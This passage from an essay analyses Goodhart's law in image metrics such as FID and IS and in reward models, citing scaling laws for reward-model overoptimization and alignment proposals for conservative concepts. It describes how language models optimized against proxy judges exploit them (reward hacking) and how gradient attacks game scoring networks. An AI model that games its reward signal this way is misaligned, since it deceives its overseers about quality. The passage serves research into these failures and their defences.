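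Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best. Similarly, the best score from 25 training runs overstates the recipe's quality because it is partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected shortfall.

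Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes candidates out of the range where the score correlated with realism. A higher IS went with more convincing images among ordinary GAN samples from CIFAR-10, but it doesn't among optimized noise patterns. Because the relationship changes sharply outside the familiar range, this kind of Goodhart failure is harder to predict from earlier data.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. A generator that has learned its training photographs well tends to get both the faces and the share of images with seat belts right, but correcting that share afterwards doesn't repair the faces.

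Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the measure for their own ends, as the Kaggle entrants did when they disguised training photographs as generated dogs. Despite its name, an adversarial example doesn't have to involve such a person. If a generator happens to produce one during training, that is extremal Goodhart, because nobody intended it.

Enough optimization pressure will cause extremal Goodhart if a score's optimum is misplaced, but only may cause it if the optimum is not unique. Regressional Goodhart can happen in either case, because it requires only noise and selection. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much all these effects matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized.

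### Reward models: quality rises, then falls

The best measurements of such effects come from reward models, networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. Developers use them in place of human raters when training language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked what happens to true quality as a language model optimizes against one. (This is a different Gao from the one who designed AdvFD.)

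Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers.

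They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized and original distributions of answers. For best-of-$n$ this is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 1.4 nats for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a starting score of zero, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early rise and $\beta$ sets the later decline, and each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take nearly 200 billion answers, so selection can pass the peak but would run out of candidates long before the score returned to zero. Reinforcement learning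 can go much further because each update starts from the result of the last one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score at first rises more slowly than the proxy score, which they attribute partly to regressional Goodhart, and later falls, which they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. They don't think their language models were capable enough for adversarial Goodhart, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

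Two later papers found similar behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and they note that performance can either level off or decline past a certain point.

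All three papers use another model as the measure of true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The curves therefore show how a smaller model's scores diverge from a larger model's, and the divergence from human judgment could be worse.

Reward models also resemble IS more than FID. A reward model scores each answer separately and has no reference set, so its design doesn't ensure that the highest-scoring answers are ones people would prefer. FID, by contrast, can't fall below zero, and real images score close to zero. The reward-model curves are therefore a better guide to IS, and to learned preference scores for images, than to FID.

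### Has anyone measured such a curve for images?

Image generators can train directly on learned scores for beauty, human preference or agreement with a prompt. Gao and colleagues, who designed AdvFD, write in their review of this work that such training can lead to over-optimization, and they cite recent attempts to prevent it. Zhai and colleagues' *MIRA* (2025) limits how far a text-to-image model can optimize the reward during sampling. Mao and colleagues' *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2026) keeps updating the reward model against the generator's latest images. These defences suggest that the problem is common in practice, but they don't show how far a generator can optimize a preference score before its images get worse.

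For FID, nobody appears to have measured a full curve of human-rated quality against optimization. The closest result is the pair of JiT-B checkpoints used in the AdvFD paper to demonstrate Fréchet hacking. Two points can show that distances in two feature spaces diverge, but not where quality peaks. The stress test that pushed IS to 660 shows how bad image quality can get at the far end of the curve, though it used an extreme learning rate.

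The CGS-GAN study did collect human ratings along a training run, but that generator wasn't training on FID.

The curve would also need a different horizontal axis. One-step generators don't compute the probability of an image, so researchers can't calculate the KL divergence from the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, which suggests using that score instead. For FID, researchers could plot human ratings of generators saved during Inception-only training against their training FID, and measure variety separately.

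### Objections to the general argument

FID has guided research for nearly a decade, and generators now make much better images. This is the best evidence that moderate optimization toward an imperfect metric can be useful. It doesn't conflict with the reward-model curves, which also rise at first. The optimization has also been fairly weak. Choosing the best of 100 independent candidates amounts to 3.6 nats by the best-of-$n$ formula, and those candidates were trained on other objectives by people who also looked at the images.

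Some of the apparent progress may also have come from tuning. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic and colleagues, 2017), which Barratt and Sharma cite, found no clear evidence that any of the GANs it compared was better than the others once each had enough computation to tune its settings. That result covers only early GANs. People have since come to mistake generated images for photographs more often, and that improvement is too large for tuning to explain.

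The strongest attacks follow the judge's gradients. Ordinary researchers may not do this, but training on FID is now fairly easy because Inception-v3 and the code for FD-loss are public. Withholding the gradients would help but wouldn't remove the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the gold score peak and decline even with best-of-$n$, which uses only scores. For images, matching the top predicted class lowered FID by about a tenth without any gradient.

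Inception-v3 is also old and small. Results from reward models suggest that a larger scoring network would be more robust to optimization, since $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Each tenfold increase in size reduced $\beta$ by roughly the same amount. More training data also helped. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same error on ordinary test comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size.

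That last finding doesn't seem to carry over to image classifiers, since the robust classifier that produced recognizable dogs and birds was much less accurate than Inception-v3. This may be because language models produce text from a limited vocabulary, whereas Barratt and Sharma adjusted every pixel. Fixing one known weakness at a time may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for a preference for long answers didn't reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse.

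The most promising reply is a judge that keeps learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining a reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k.$$

Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each additional model adds less. Retraining also does not reduce the $\alpha$ part of the shortfall. These are calculations from the fitted curve, and the researchers expect them to fail when $k$ is large.

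Each retraining also needs new information about quality. In the reward-model experiments, a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. AdvFD gets new information more easily because its images are already labeled as real or generated. Beauty and helpfulness have no such ready-made labels. Even for realism, the learning judge can have too much weight. When Gao and colleagues doubled its weight from the best setting, JiT-B's average distance in the held-out feature spaces rose from 6.03 to 6.74.

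### Staying within typical instances

*Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard pushes them out of the typical range. One proposal in AI alignment tries to use this by having an AI system learn a conservative concept of what people want and act only within it. Taylor and colleagues discuss the proposal in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it on the website Arbital.

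Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines the task as finding a simple boundary around the positive examples that lets in as little else as possible. Suppose someone labels 3, 5, 13 and 19 as instances of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 as non-instances. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits every label, but it also includes a billion and one. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and more conservative, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. A list of the four numbers is as conservative as possible, but it doesn't generalize beyond them.

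A standard illustration is an AI asked to make a burrito. Its training could include a burrito with botulinum toxin, labelled as a bad example, but nobody can list every possible poison. In a passage that Christiano (2016) quotes, the hope is that a conservative system would leave the toxin out because none of the good examples contained it.

A comment on Arbital suggests making whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given uncertainty about what the word means, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. Yudkowsky doubts that this achieves the same end. If the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones stale, a system with a simple concept might maximize whatever separates the two groups, and could then prefer something fresher than any burrito ever made.

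Inception-v3 has a similar problem. It was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and its probabilities must add up to one, so it has no way to label an image of static "none of these". Its container ship class extends well beyond photographs of container ships.

The noise got a better FID than photographs even though FID looks more conservative, penalizing a set of images whose features aren't typical of real ones. Typical averages in a fixed feature space don't guarantee typical images, so a conservative concept built on such averages would have the same problem.

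Restricting the search worked better. Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of a GAN's samples by IS, so no image could become more than 100 times as likely as before, and people found the selected images more convincing. A discriminator, which learns to distinguish real images from the generator's current output, also seems to help, since SNGAN began to produce artifacts without one.

However, staying typical reduces variety. Strong guidance made DiT-XL/2's individual images more convincing but much less varied as a set. A conservative image generator might fail to produce unusual dogs that really exist.

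None of these experiments used a judge designed to be conservative, so the failures of Inception-v3 don't show that such a judge would fail. Image metrics also can't test the harder part of the proposal. The page *identify goal concept*, on how to communicate a goal to an AI, describes a system that should fetch a real strawberry and not a plastic one that looks the same to its webcam. An image generator succeeds completely if nobody can tell its picture from a photograph of a strawberry, but the same picture could be a failure for the system with the webcam, and no measure of visual realism would detect that failure.
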